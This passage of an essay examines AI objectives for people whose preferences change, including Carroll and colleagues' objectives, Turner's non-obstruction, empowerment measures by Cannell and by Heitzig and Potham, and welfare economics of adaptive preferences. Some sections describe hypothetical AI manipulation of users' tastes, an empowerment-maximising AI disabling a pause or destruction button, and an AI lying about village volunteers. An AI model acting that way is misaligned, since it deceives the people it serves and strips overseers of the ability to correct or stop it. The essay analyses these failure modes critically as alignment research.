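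| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it can still lead people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | The AI may act only if none of them would rather it did nothing, which often rules out everything else |

Several of these objectives are close to existing methods. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the first, and the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgments of finished answers resembles the second. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a version of privileged reward. The natural shifts objective is the counterfactual one. Carroll and colleagues say that the work on preference shifts in recommenders and on path-specific objectives implicitly uses something like it.

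Derek's case shows that a counterfactual goal doesn't remove every reason to influence people. Without the AI, he would keep wanting to be a poet but never act on it. An AI that serves this want encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he is miserable, scoring −10 per step by his new wants, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still scores outcomes by his old ones. On Farquhar and colleagues' definition, the AI has no incentive to control his preferences, since it gains nothing from the change itself. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an AI has an incentive to influence someone if every best course of action changes how that person's wants develop.

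ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious of the eight. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. Among the acceptable plans, the objective also rules out any that another acceptable plan improves on for some version of the person without being worse for any other version. Suppose an evening at home is worth 3 to the teacher whatever his tastes, and he would value art at only 1 if he became a gambler. His present self would rather stay at home than gamble (3 against 2), and the gambler he could become would rather stay at home than see art (3 against 1). The assistant therefore leaves him at home, although he likes art and has never gambled, because it could turn him into someone who would prefer staying at home to seeing art.

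These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. A goal that fails mostly for frustrated poets might be much better than one that fails in ordinary conversations with a chatbot. Carroll and colleagues point out that they assumed the AI already knew all the wants a person could have and how its actions would change them. Real systems would have to learn both. They expect designers to have to choose between AI that often does nothing and AI whose makers have decided which influences are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people often manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wants are changing.

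### Counsel and manipulation

Friends manage partly because they can tell advice from manipulation, so designers might try to forbid manipulation directly. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that there is a principled line between the two. He thinks people call something manipulation when an action seems to come from somebody else's will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob. But this treats a person's will as if it had no causes, and even Ahmed's honest decisions are caused by things like his biology and everything anyone has ever told him. The better an AI can predict people, the less use it will have for a concept that depends on ignoring those causes. Byrnes adds that whether we call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" tends to depend on whether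 we like it.

He applies this to a stopgap that Max Harms proposed in a 2024 post, *Formal Faux Corrigibility*. Harms would compare a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalise the AI for the difference. This is stricter than scoring the teacher's evenings by his counterfactual tastes, because it penalises any change the AI causes, good or bad. Harms admitted that it would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the proposal was worse than Harms had suggested, because learning plain facts can also change what people want.

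Harms answered in the comments that he meant terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, and not plans for getting them. An AI could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plan to go there but not what he wanted. It should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then added a note to his post saying that he might have overstated his criticism. He still had no idea how to give such an abstract distinction to the kind of AI he works on, whose motivations would loosely resemble those of the human brain.

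Harms's rule does allow a lot of useful advice because it distinguishes values from plans, but that distinction is harder to apply when people aren't sure what they want for its own sake. If the woman learns that women in the next province run their own shops, she may revise a plan for getting money, or she may start to want independence for the first time. The rule would allow the first and penalise the second, and she might not know which had happened. It would also stop an AI from telling people about the pigs, even if the stories were true and people would have been glad to know.

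Other commenters thought Byrnes had given up too early. One defined deception without mentioning free will: A deceives H if A tells H something false or incomplete, H predictably forms false beliefs, and H's resulting actions serve A's preferences. This seems right, and it covers the chatbot that lied about the booking, but not an assistant that turns the teacher into a gambler without misleading him. Another said that consent makes some cases clear, as when people ask a therapist to help them change. A third replied that the number of people who agree to therapy or coaching and later feel manipulated is well above zero.

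One commenter also suggested telling an AI not to do anything its user would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. Another objected that a clever AI with a slight liking for pink ponies could search for methods of persuasion that the user wouldn't recognise as manipulation. The first commenter replied that if an honest AI can talk you into a future full of ponies, you probably like that future. This reply relies on what a person ends up wanting, as did the position that led the teacher to the casino. The suggestion still seems useful against crude manipulation, and it should work better the less the AI cares about the outcome.

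Byrnes considers an AI that only gives people information and doesn't care what they end up wanting. He thinks this fits people's intuitions about manipulation quite well. But he objects that nobody explains a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it, and what people understand affects what they want. A commenter proposed that the AI should try to make people understand the evidence and arguments but not try to affect their conclusions. This assistant would explain the odds at roulette as clearly as it could and be indifferent to whether the teacher played. It would still have to decide what to explain first, and Carlsmith warned that the order can change the views people end up with.

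A more elaborate proposal, which one commenter attributed with low confidence to the Alignment Research Center, would consult many possible future selves. The AI considers the person each of its possible actions would lead to, and takes an action only if those selves on the whole approve of it. If nine of ten actions leave the teacher indifferent to gambling and one makes him love it, the nine indifferent selves outvote the one who loves it. The result depends on how the designers weight the selves. In the commenter's example, a single experience would make someone care more about cats, and no experience would do the same for dogs. Giving equal weight to the selves with and without that experience would move the person halfway towards caring more about cats, and other weightings would move her more or less. Under any weighting, all of the woman's future selves would have grown up under the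 ban.

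## Can an AI avoid guessing people's goals by keeping many goals within reach?

Designers could also use a goal-agnostic objective, which scores how well people could reach many possible goals without estimating which goals they actually have. Suppose they score the retired teacher's assistant by how many kinds of evening he could have if he wanted them. As long as he can get to both the gallery and the casino, the score is the same whether he loves art or gambling, so the assistant can't raise its score by changing his tastes.

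The idea also looks promising for the woman barred from paid work. We only have to work out whether she could get a job if she wanted one, not whether she would want one under other institutions. Sen's capability approach has the same advantage, though he counts only what people have reason to value.

### No worse off, whatever the goal

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a condition he called non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals S if, for every goal g in S,

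V_g(h(g), on) ≥ V_g(h(g), off).

The function h takes a goal and returns the way people would behave if they had it. If g is painting the walls blue, h(g) is their best plan for doing so. V_g measures how well things turn out, by the standard of g, when people follow that plan with the AI on or off. Switching the AI on must not leave people less able to reach any goal in the set.

An AI can meet this condition without knowing which goal people have, because people act on their own goals. One of Turner's examples is an AI that hands over a lot of money and shuts down. The money would help someone who wants to open a school, and also someone who wants to stop it from opening. But an AI that only maximises the number of paperclips obstructs nearly every other goal. Turner thinks the condition also excludes harmful manipulation. An assistant that gets you to buy blue shoes, whatever shoes you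 wanted at first, would obstruct you given most of the tastes you might have had.

For the woman, though, the "off" case includes the ban, so an AI that leaves the ban alone passes easily. Suppose another AI helps women set up a workshop, which starts some gossip in the town. We can score her success at three possible goals out of ten:

| Her goal | AI off | AI sets up the workshop |
|---|---|---|
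| Earn her own money | 0 | 8 |
| Keep house | 10 | 10 |
| Live without gossip | 10 | 9 |

The workshop fails the test because of the loss in the last row, even though the gain in the first row is eight times as large. Existing institutions usually serve some possible goal very well, so a condition that protects every goal tends to protect those institutions too.

One critic's published reply to Turner makes a similar objection in general terms. Under Turner's condition, an AI must prefer a gain of 1 on one goal and no change on the rest to a loss of 1 on that goal and a gain of 10 on all the others. The critic was most worried about people who don't yet know which of two goals they have. A plan might be 99 per cent as good as their present one for the first goal and far better for the second. Most of them would want to hear about it, but the AI would not be allowed to tell them if hearing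 about it would make them slightly worse at reaching the first goal. After talking to Turner, the critic added that a small margin would deal with the likely cases, for example by requiring the AI to preserve only 98 per cent of what people could achieve for each goal. The workshop would still fail at 98 per cent but would pass at 90, so somebody has to decide how much loss to allow.

Another reader asked what would happen if the AI were off, since people might respond by switching on a nearly identical AI, whose own "off" case contains another, and so on. Turner replied that we should take the "off" case to mean what the designers could achieve by their own efforts over, say, a month. This stops the regress, but a month is too short for many of the goals that matter here. A woman can't become a doctor in a month with or without the AI, so an AI that closed the medical school to her would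 still pass the test.

The critic also pointed out that much depends on h. If h describes people as more competent than they are, an AI can count as non-obstructive even when it puts them in a position where a perfect planner would do well but an ordinary person would do badly.

Turner uses non-obstruction to explain that people want an AI they can correct because they may be wrong about their goals or change them. He never meant designers to train an AI on this condition. He says that nobody can work out h, and that non-obstruction is no more an approach to making AI safe than Kepler's laws are an approach to reaching the moon. His explanation is quite convincing, but the critic's objection still has some force against it, because people who want to be able to correct an AI may also want it to tell them things that make one of their possible goals slightly harder to reach.

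### Rewarding an AI for other people's power

Other researchers do want to build AI systems with a goal-agnostic objective. Many start from empowerment, a quantity that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much information an agent can send through its actions to its own later observations. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable results has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment.

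In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell proposes that an AI should maximise other people's empowerment instead of its own. He argues that health, knowledge, money and influence help with almost any long-term goal, so an AI that gives people more of them doesn't need a detailed model of their values. He also thinks the values that differ most from a wish for power are the most likely to change, and an AI that locked them in could do great harm. He grants that people care about some other things, such as sex and love. People who want fewer options, like Elster's couples who marry partly to make leaving harder, are a more difficult case for his proposal.

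Cannell notes that an AI could cheat on the original measure by standing a person in front of a mirror, which would raise her score by giving her a great deal of control over what she sees. To prevent this wireheading, Cannell proposes measuring her influence on the state of the world instead of on her observations. A naive measure would still treat billions of dollars in cryptocurrency as already hers, because some sequence of keystrokes would give her control of the money, even though she has no way to find that sequence.

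Empowerment is also hard to compute. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, mention an early substitute from Du and colleagues' *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), the variance of the end states that a person would reach by acting at random. This is a crude guide to what people can do on purpose. It can rank two distant options above ten nearby ones, since two end points at −10 and 10 have a variance of 100, while ten points spaced evenly from −4.5 to 4.5 have a variance of 8.25. A career like surgery would hardly count, because it takes years of deliberate steps that a person acting at random would almost never complete.

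Cannell also reports a test by Franzmeyer and colleagues at Oxford and DeepMind, who rewarded a simulated assistant for the range of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. In a simple grid world, the assistant opened a door for the leader. When it planned far enough ahead, it also moved aside to let the leader enter a tunnel with a reward at the end, though it had no information about the reward. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because an agent in a tunnel has few places to go. A parent who keeps a daughter out of a convent because nuns have few choices makes a similar mistake. In a game of tag, assistants rewarded this way protected their leader better than assistants trained directly for the task. Cannell attributes this to their more frequent feedback.

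### Counting the goals a person could attain

Heitzig and Potham measure power by goals instead. Their AI needs a list of a person's possible goals, each defined as the set of states of the world in which she has attained it. It also needs models of how she would behave if she had each goal and how the world would respond. It forms no belief about which goal she has.

For each goal g, the AI calculates C_g, her discounted chance of attaining it. C_g is 1 if she has attained the goal already. Otherwise it is the average value C_g will have one step later, multiplied by a factor γ slightly below 1. If γ is 0.9 and she is certain to attain the goal in three steps, C_g is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Her power is

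I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ,

where the sum runs over every goal on the list. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive this formula from seven axioms about how power should behave. The axioms require ζ to be greater than 1, which makes one reliable goal worth more than two doubtful ones, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that exponent and four goals, the results are:

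| Her chance of attaining each goal | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 2 bits |
| 50% | 1 | 0 bits |
| 25% | 0.25 | −2 bits |

If the last row describes someone who gets one of four outcomes by lottery whatever she does, she has no power and the result depends entirely on chance. The exponent 2 puts her exactly as far below zero as the person in the first row is above it, which is one of Heitzig and Potham's reasons for choosing that exponent.

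By this measure, the ban can count as a loss whatever the woman tells the interviewer. Suppose the list contains only keeping house and having a job. Under the ban she can only keep house, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the ban ends and she can get a job whenever she wants one, she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

An AI that serves many people has to combine measures of each person's power into one number. Heitzig and Potham use the formula P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where I is a person's power in bits and a larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power. If ξ is 1 and two people have one bit each, no gain to one of them can make up for taking away the other's last choice, though large enough gains to two other people with one bit each can. The formula implies that ξ would have to be about 20 to protect one woman's last choice against gains to a million men who started with one bit each.

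Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version of the measure in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and the square she was trying to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and get out of her way. The method can therefore produce helpful behaviour without guessing the person's goal, at least in a very small world. But the test avoids the hardest part of the problem, because the researchers could list every open square as a possible goal. They call for tests with real people, and the 2026 paper leaves further tests to later work.

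### How many goals is a job?

In real life, somebody has to decide what counts as one goal. Suppose the woman could certainly attain any of four goals: keeping house, sewing, gardening and having a job. She has 2 bits of power. If we split "having a job" into eight occupations, each of which she could certainly enter, the sum rises from 4 to 3 + 8 = 11 and her power to log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits, although nothing in her life has changed.

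Heitzig and Potham don't give this calculation, but it follows from their formula, and their axioms force the increase whatever the exponent. One axiom says that adding a goal she can't attain leaves her power unchanged. Another says that her power rises whenever any goal becomes more attainable. So we can let one occupation stand in for "having a job", add the other seven as unattainable goals at no cost, and then raise their chances from 0 to 1, which must increase the total. (Splitting a goal needn't raise power if the pieces are much less certain than the whole. Eight occupations at one chance in eight each would add only 8/64 to the sum.)

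This could change what an AI does. Suppose people who grew up under the ban wrote the list. It has eight household goals that the woman can already attain, four kinds of garment that she could make only with a sewing machine, and one entry for paid work. An AI can either get her a work permit or buy her the machine. With the permit she could attain nine goals, which is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. With the machine she could attain twelve, which is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, so the AI would tend to buy the machine. If the list divided paid work into twenty occupations, the permit would bring her to 28 goals, or 4.81 bits, and the AI would tend to get her the permit instead. The AI doesn't guess what she wants, but its choice depends on how finely other people have divided the things a woman might do.

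Heitzig and Potham hope to take the list of goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general, which would require no data about any particular person. This requires much less of a language model than silicon sampling does. The model only has to include each goal, without estimating how many women would want a job under other institutions, because a goal that one person in a million holds counts as much as one that everybody holds. But people write much more about some goals than others, and a model trained on their writing may divide the goals they write about most more finely. If a society writes little about women who work, for example, its texts are a poor guide to how many goals those women have. The list may also omit a way of life that nobody has thought of yet.

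In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham accept that the list of goals invites distortion and manipulation, because it may divide some goals into many more variations than others. They suggest replacing the list by treating every state in the AI's model of the world as a possible goal. But a modeller can also divide some states more finely than others. Suppose the woman can move to either of two final states, at home or in a job. Counting the state she is in now, she has three goals, which is about 1.58 bits if we ignore discounting. If the modeller records training as a separate stage before the job, she has four goals and 2 bits. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham had rejected single states as goals, partly because the results would not change sensibly when someone refined the model.

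They also consider a compromise in which the AI gradually learns what people want and gives more weight to likelier goals. This would stop a list of garments from outweighing a job that someone badly wants. But it would also bring back the original problem, because the AI would learn the weights from people whom the ban had influenced. If a woman had given up on working, the AI would give that goal a low weight.

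An AI that could edit its own list of goals could also raise the woman's measured power without doing anything for her, which would be wireheading. Splitting one goal into eight raised it by almost 1.5 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might similarly produce convenient but inaccurate lists and models of the world, and they want independent researchers to try to break the whole system.

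### What would she do if she wanted a job?

The behaviour model raises a problem even when everyone agrees on the list. Like Turner's h, it has to predict what the woman would do if she wanted a job, although she says she doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann called such a function a planner, and they proved that behaviour alone can't identify either the planner or her goals. Suppose the ban has ended and she refuses a job. Her refusal fits a planner that always does whatever serves her goal. Under that planner, she would have accepted the job if she had wanted it, so she has 1 bit of power. Her refusal also fits a planner that refuses jobs whatever her goal is, which gives her 0 bits, the same as under the ban. An AI that used the second planner would calculate that ending the ban gains her nothing.

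Heitzig and Potham's own, more realistic example of a behaviour model assumes that people sometimes follow habits and social norms and sometimes pursue their goals, with occasional mistakes. Suppose the model predicts that, even if the woman wanted a job, habit would keep her at home nine times out of ten. Her chance of reaching each goal, if she had it, would be 1 for keeping house and 0.1 for working. Ending the ban would raise her power from 0 to log₂(1 + 0.01), or about 0.014 bits. Keeping the ban but offering her a second brand of soap would give her a full bit, if the list treated each brand as a separate goal.

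The low figure for the job may be correct. If her neighbours' disapproval would keep her at home, the right to work does little for her by itself, and a measure that counted legal rights would overstate her freedom. But the figure may be wrong, because the evidence about how women behave under the ban comes mostly from women who say they don't want jobs. Someone who badly wanted one might break the habit at once. To find out whether the figure is right, the modeller needs to know how she would act with a goal she doesn't have, in conditions she hasn't lived in.

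The behaviour model also affects what the AI would try to change. If the woman's habit disappeared, the same legal right would be worth a full bit to her, so an AI that could weaken the habit would have a reason to do so. It might encourage her to think for herself, or wear down a proud housewife who had never asked for its help. Heitzig and Potham make a similar point about rationality when they say that an AI may prefer situations in which people make fewer mistakes. They count this as an advantage, and it often would be, for instance if the AI let someone sleep before asking her to sign a contract.

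### Too many options, off switches and useful lies

Because the measure accounts for people's mistakes, it avoids some of the faults of maximizing the number of options. A longer menu can reduce people's power if it makes them choose badly. In Heitzig and Potham's example, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably a person picks the option that serves her goal. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six.

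The AI may also ask people to confirm their orders. Suppose someone wants it to do either A or B and gives the wrong order one time in ten. With γ = 0.99, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is about 0.89 if the AI obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. Asking once raises her power from about 0.67 to 0.89 bits. Asking twice would take longer and lower her power slightly.

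We can be less sure that such an AI would let people switch it off. Heitzig and Potham expect it to leave a pause button working in most cases but to disable a button that would destroy it, because people would then lose its help permanently. It may also disable the pause button if it expects people to use it often and to lose a lot of power while it is off. In one of their simulations, the person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. If there is also an appreciable chance that she would destroy the AI, it leaves the pause button working only if the chance that she will press it at any given opportunity is below about one in eleven. So the people the AI helps most could find it hardest to stop. Turner wanted people to be able to correct the AI, but it might refuse correction on the ground that it was keeping their options open.

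Heitzig and Potham also list manipulation of beliefs as a possible effect, since the AI might mislead people about one another if the truth would leave them less able to reach their goals. Suppose a village needs sixty households to dig a well, and each household will help only if it expects sixty to turn up. Most expect forty. An AI that falsely announces seventy volunteers gets the well dug, and everyone has more options afterwards. It could perhaps weaken the norm against women's work in the same way, by telling each woman that most of her neighbours privately approve of women working. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI when people's beliefs about one another differ from its own predictions. They also say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since the AI would cause them only when doing so increases people's total power. Many of the villagers would probably disagree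 if they found out. Their objection would affect the score only if the list of goals included something like knowing the truth about one's neighbours, and even then it would be one goal among many.

Under this measure, an AI has no such reason to change what people want. Converting the teacher to gambling doesn't increase the number of evenings he could have, so the designers don't need to draw a line between counsel and manipulation, which Byrnes doubted anyone could do. But the AI also has no reason to avoid converting him. If the assistant's bookings accidentally turn him into a gambler, he loses no power by this measure as long as he could still get to the gallery if he wanted to.

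## If every society teaches people to prefer it, is there a way out of the circle?

Much of the difficulty so far has come from not knowing what people would want under other institutions. But even if we knew, we might still be unable to say which institutions are better. Let A be a set of institutions that includes the ban on women's paid work, and let B be a set without it. Suppose a perfectly reliable source tells us which of the two most people would prefer if they had grown up under A, and which they would prefer if they had grown up under B. The source could report four things:

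| Case | People raised under A prefer | People raised under B prefer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | B | None |
| 4 | B | A | None |

In case 2, people raised under the ban want it gone despite what their schools and parents taught them, and people raised without it don't want it back. This is about as strong as evidence from people's wants can get. Anyone who trusts it must also trust the wants in case 1, however much she dislikes the ban. In both cases, though, the agreement could come from something that A and B share. If parents in both societies teach girls that earning money is for men, that could explain why both populations in case 1 prefer the ban.

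In case 3, each population prefers what it knows. In Elster's version of the Industrial Revolution, people likewise preferred pre-industrial life before the change and early industrial life after it. Comparing levels of support can't settle which society is better. If 70 per cent of people raised under A prefer A, and 90 per cent of people raised under B prefer B, B may have more support because it is better or because its schools are better at teaching loyalty. Someone could also argue that people raised under B deserve more trust because they are freer. That may well be true, but the argument then relies on the value of freedom, which did not come from the wants of the two populations.

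In case 4, a government that always did what people wanted would lift the ban, find that the next generation wanted it back, restore it, and then repeat the cycle. Perhaps each population knows the drawbacks of its own institutions from experience but has only heard about the attractions of the other's. That would be a good reason to tell both populations more, but we can't use their present wants to rank A and B.

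*A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, by the American economists Albert and Hahnel, raises a similar problem about markets. Economists traditionally approve of an economy in which the supply of goods closely fits people's wants. But this fit could also arise because people's wants have adjusted to the supply, so that, as the economist Robert Pollak put it, "people come to want what they get".

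### A series of improvements

The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has been working on case 3 since 1971. He compares preferences that change with the economy to a measuring rod whose length changes with the table it measures. Such a rod could still be useful to someone who knew how its length changed. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) therefore looks for a rule about how preferences change that would let economists still use them to judge welfare.

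He calls preferences that follow this rule "adaptive", but he uses the word differently from Elster and Sen. Preferences are adaptive in his sense if, whenever a person used to x would prefer y to x, she would also prefer y to x once she was used to y. For example, if someone in Berlin would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris after she has moved there. This definition excludes case 4 and allows the other three. It even covers people whose tastes never change. It doesn't require anyone to have given up wanting something, so a woman who takes a job expecting to like it, and does like it, also fits. Elster's fox fits too if he would want the grapes once he had them. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) accepts that the two meanings are closely related. He also calls the pattern "preference conservatism", so we can call these preferences conservative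 to avoid confusion.

An improving sequence is a series of situations in which the person prefers each situation to the one before, judging by the preferences she has after getting used to the earlier one. Suppose a woman who is used to working x hours a week gives a week of y hours the score

y − (y − x)²/20.

The first term means that she likes working longer hours, and the second that she dislikes sudden change. Under the ban, she is used to 0 hours, so she scores a forty-hour week at 40 − 80 = −40 and staying at home at 0, and would refuse a full-time job. A woman used to forty hours scores her present week at 40 and staying at home at −80, so she would refuse to give up work. Each prefers what she has, as in case 3.

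But the woman at home would accept a ten-hour week, which she scores at 10 − 5 = 5. Once she is used to ten hours, she prefers twenty (15 against 10), and further steps of ten bring her to forty. She would never agree to a step back down, so an improving sequence leads from the ban to full-time work but not from full-time work to the ban. In von Weizsäcker's view, full-time work is in this sense better for her, although she would refuse to go there in one jump.

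The method would be useless if a person could follow an improving sequence in a circle, and conservative preferences alone don't prevent this. Von Weizsäcker gives an abstract example with three options, which we can apply to women's work:

| What a woman is used to | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| The ban | Part-time work, the ban, full-time work |
| Part-time work | Full-time work, part-time work, the ban |
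| Full-time work | The ban, full-time work, part-time work |

Her preferences are conservative for every pair of options, yet she would willingly move from the ban to part-time work, then to full-time work, and then back to the ban.

Von Weizsäcker proves that such circles are impossible if people are choosing between bundles of goods, their preferences are conservative, and three more conditions hold:

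1. **Continuity.** Very small changes in the bundles or in a person's tastes don't reverse a strict preference.
2. **Non-satiation.** Whatever her tastes, she prefers a bundle that has more of every good.
3. **Regularity.** An indifference curve joins bundles that a person likes equally. With two goods, if the curves for two different sets of tastes pass through the same bundle, they either coincide or meet nowhere else. With more goods, he also needs a form of triangle inequality.

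He also proves a converse. If no improving sequence is circular, and what a person ends up buying on a given budget doesn't depend on her initial tastes, then her preferences are conservative and there is a function V that ranks all the bundles. V(y) is greater than V(x) when an improving sequence leads from x to y.

The full proof that circles are impossible is long, but he suggests a short one for the case where satisfaction is measurable and people get the most from a situation once they are used to it. Let U(y; x) be the satisfaction that a person used to x gets from y. If she prefers to move from x to y, then U(y; x) > U(x; x). Once she is used to y, she gets at least as much from it as before, so

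U(y; y) ≥ U(y; x) > U(x; x).

The satisfaction she gets from what she is used to therefore rises with every step, so it can't return to where it began. But the short proof compares a person's satisfaction under different tastes, which the full proof doesn't need to do. If we could make such comparisons, we could often settle case 3 directly by asking which population was more satisfied.

### Does a series of improvements lead somewhere better?

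If the example about work used cigarettes a day instead of hours a week, the same formula would take a non-smoker to forty a day by steps she agreed to, and she would never agree to cut down. Pollak made this objection with an example that Albert and Hahnel quote. A non-smoker who would refuse to smoke three packs a day might accept half a pack, then a whole pack once she was used to that, and so on up to three. Pollak was "loath to conclude" that she would be better off. He thought that if she would accept the small steps but not one large one, she had failed to understand how habits form.

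Pollak also argued that, with more than two goods, the long-run ranking exists only in special cases. Von Weizsäcker later claimed to have proved his results for any number of goods. Both could be right, because the later proofs rely on extra conditions that may hold only in special cases.

Albert and Hahnel share Pollak's doubts about people who don't foresee how their habits will change them. They would instead ask what a person would choose if she took into account how each choice would change her later wants. This works well for the smoker, who would probably refuse the first cigarette if she knew where it led. It helps less with the ban. A woman who foresaw that ten hours of work would eventually make her want a career might accept or refuse the job for that reason. Either way, we would be judging the two lives by the wants of someone who grew up under A.

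Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, criticises a further assumption, von Weizsäcker's Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, people would choose an improving sequence over staying where they are, even though they know it will change their wants. Vanberg finds this plausible for learning the piano but not for drinking or smoking. He adds that even if a woman would agree to go from x to z by small steps, it doesn't follow that anyone else may judge z better for her. An official who used the ranking V might send her straight to a forty-hour week against her will, as a parent forces a child to practise the piano. Vanberg argues that if what matters is that people make their own choices, we don't need a single correct ranking.

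Elster's objection to relying on adapted wants also applies here. Part of it, according to the preface to a later edition of *Sour Grapes*, is that if people's preferences were infinitely adaptive, anything we did would satisfy them, so we couldn't use their wants to decide what to do. Von Weizsäcker's non-satiation condition, that people always prefer more of everything, rules this out for goods. But a change of institutions seldom gives anyone more of everything. If the ban ended, a woman might earn wages but lose some of her neighbours' respect. If people had adapted to the ban completely, they might refuse every step away from it, and no improving sequence would begin.

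The other part, which the fox illustrates, is that satisfying an adapted want doesn't intuitively seem to be enough. In an improving sequence, a person approves of each step according to the wants that the previous step gave her. In a passage that Albert and Hahnel quote, Elster recalls a childhood fantasy of walking through a landscape that kept changing around him so that he never had to go uphill. Von Weizsäcker's result shows that, under his conditions, an improving sequence can't return to its starting point, but it doesn't show that the end point is worth reaching.

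The result also concerns one person whose own consumption changes her tastes. A reform that took several generations would affect different people at each step, and the girls born at the end would never have agreed to the earlier steps. Von Weizsäcker does discuss how people influence one another, and in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) he argues that institutions can be stable and legitimate only if preferences are conservative. In other work, he reasons that because behaviour is fairly predictable, preferences must be conservative. Vanberg replies that this inference treats conservative preferences and their opposite as the only possibilities, when some other theory might also explain the predictability.

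Von Weizsäcker recognizes that conservative preferences can trap a democracy, because a majority will tend to vote for what it has, even if it would have been glad of the change afterwards. He therefore relies on entrepreneurs, who can introduce a new product without asking the majority first. This may work well for telephones, but no entrepreneur can legally hire women while the ban lasts. In *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy* (2017), he adds that a market economy needs a deliberative democracy to be legitimate, because people influence one another's preferences and those influences need competition. In the woman's town, someone would first have to make such competition possible.

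### Is the circle vicious?

If we had to start from a judgement that no institution had influenced, we could not judge institutions by wants that institutions have shaped. But people in other fields manage without an independent starting point. Astronomers, for example, test theories about light with telescopes that they correct using theories about light.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a similar method for logic in 1955. We accept a rule of inference because it fits the particular inferences we accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to give up. John Rawls applied the method to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its goal reflective equilibrium. A person compares her judgements about particular cases with general principles, treating every judgement as open to revision. Where the two conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure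 of, and she continues until they fit together.

Suppose a man in the woman's town believes that adults should be free to earn a living, that women shouldn't have jobs, and that women can't keep accounts. The third belief has let him hold the first two together, because he thinks an employer would cheat a woman who couldn't check her wages. Then he learns that a widow has secretly kept the accounts of the town's mill for ten years. He has to give up his belief that women can't keep accounts, and he may decide he is surer that adults should be free to earn a living than that women shouldn't have jobs. He learned all three beliefs in the same town, but they were not consistent, and the inconsistency gave him a way to criticise what he had learned.

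But he could also make his views consistent by restricting his first belief to men. Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium only rearranges people's prejudices. Norman Daniels answered this kind of complaint in 1979 by defending a wide version of the method, in which people also test their principles against theories from fields such as psychology and history. If the man learned that the town's guilds had invented the ban to keep wages up, he might trust it less. The wide version is clearly better, but it still allows more than one stable result. Someone who knows the history and sincerely believes that a good wife stays at home may have nothing to revise.

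In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen asks people to test their views in public discussion that includes people from other societies. He takes this idea from Adam Smith, who thought we could examine our own customs properly only from a certain distance. Smith's example was the killing of newborn children in ancient Greece, a practice so familiar that even Plato and Aristotle approved of it. Sen distinguishes closed impartiality, in which members of a society are fair to one another, from open impartiality, in which they also listen to outsiders. Outsiders don't get a vote, but they offer arguments and experience that members might not have considered. Sen thinks Americans could benefit from outside criticism of the death penalty, just as Afghans could from outside criticism of stoning.

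He also points out that a closed group can't simply let its members decide everything, because its decisions affect who its members will be. The missing women of India are an extreme example.

The same institutions may have shaped both the discussion and the people in it. In the woman's town, men may chair the meetings, and a woman who speaks may damage her daughters' chances of marriage. People may accept "a good wife stays at home" as an argument but dismiss "I'd like some money of my own" as greed. Inviting foreigners doesn't change who chairs the meetings, and the foreigners' views also depend on their upbringing. One who finds the ban ridiculous may simply come from the second population in case 3.

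Still, foreigners can help even if they are as biased as the townspeople, provided their biases are different. Suppose an argument for the ban contains a mistake, and each of three people has a 50 per cent chance of missing it. If their chances are independent, all three will miss it only one time in eight. If they have all learned the same blind spot, they will all miss it half the time. So a discussion needs people influenced by different institutions, but none of them has to be free of institutional influence. The weakness of this approach is that some influences are nearly universal. Ancient Greeks, Persians and Egyptians would have brought many points of view to a discussion, but probably few of them would have objected to slavery.

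Sen also doesn't require a discussion to produce a complete ranking of societies. People can agree that girls should get as much food as boys while disagreeing about whether married women should work. Public reasoning could therefore settle parts of case 3 and leave the rest open. The circle doesn't seem vicious, since people can correct particular mistakes from inside it. But nothing guarantees that they will, and the people with the most to contribute may have the most trouble being heard.

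### Trying wider options for a while

Discussion can only use the experience people already have. A trial could give them more, and it is easier to agree to if they can reverse it. Suppose the government lifts the ban in some towns for five years, lets any woman leave her job whenever she likes, and asks women before and after whether they want the ban. Each woman's two answers place her in one of the four cases:

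| Before the trial | After it | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the ban | Wants the ban | 1 |
| Wants it lifted | Wants it lifted | 2 |
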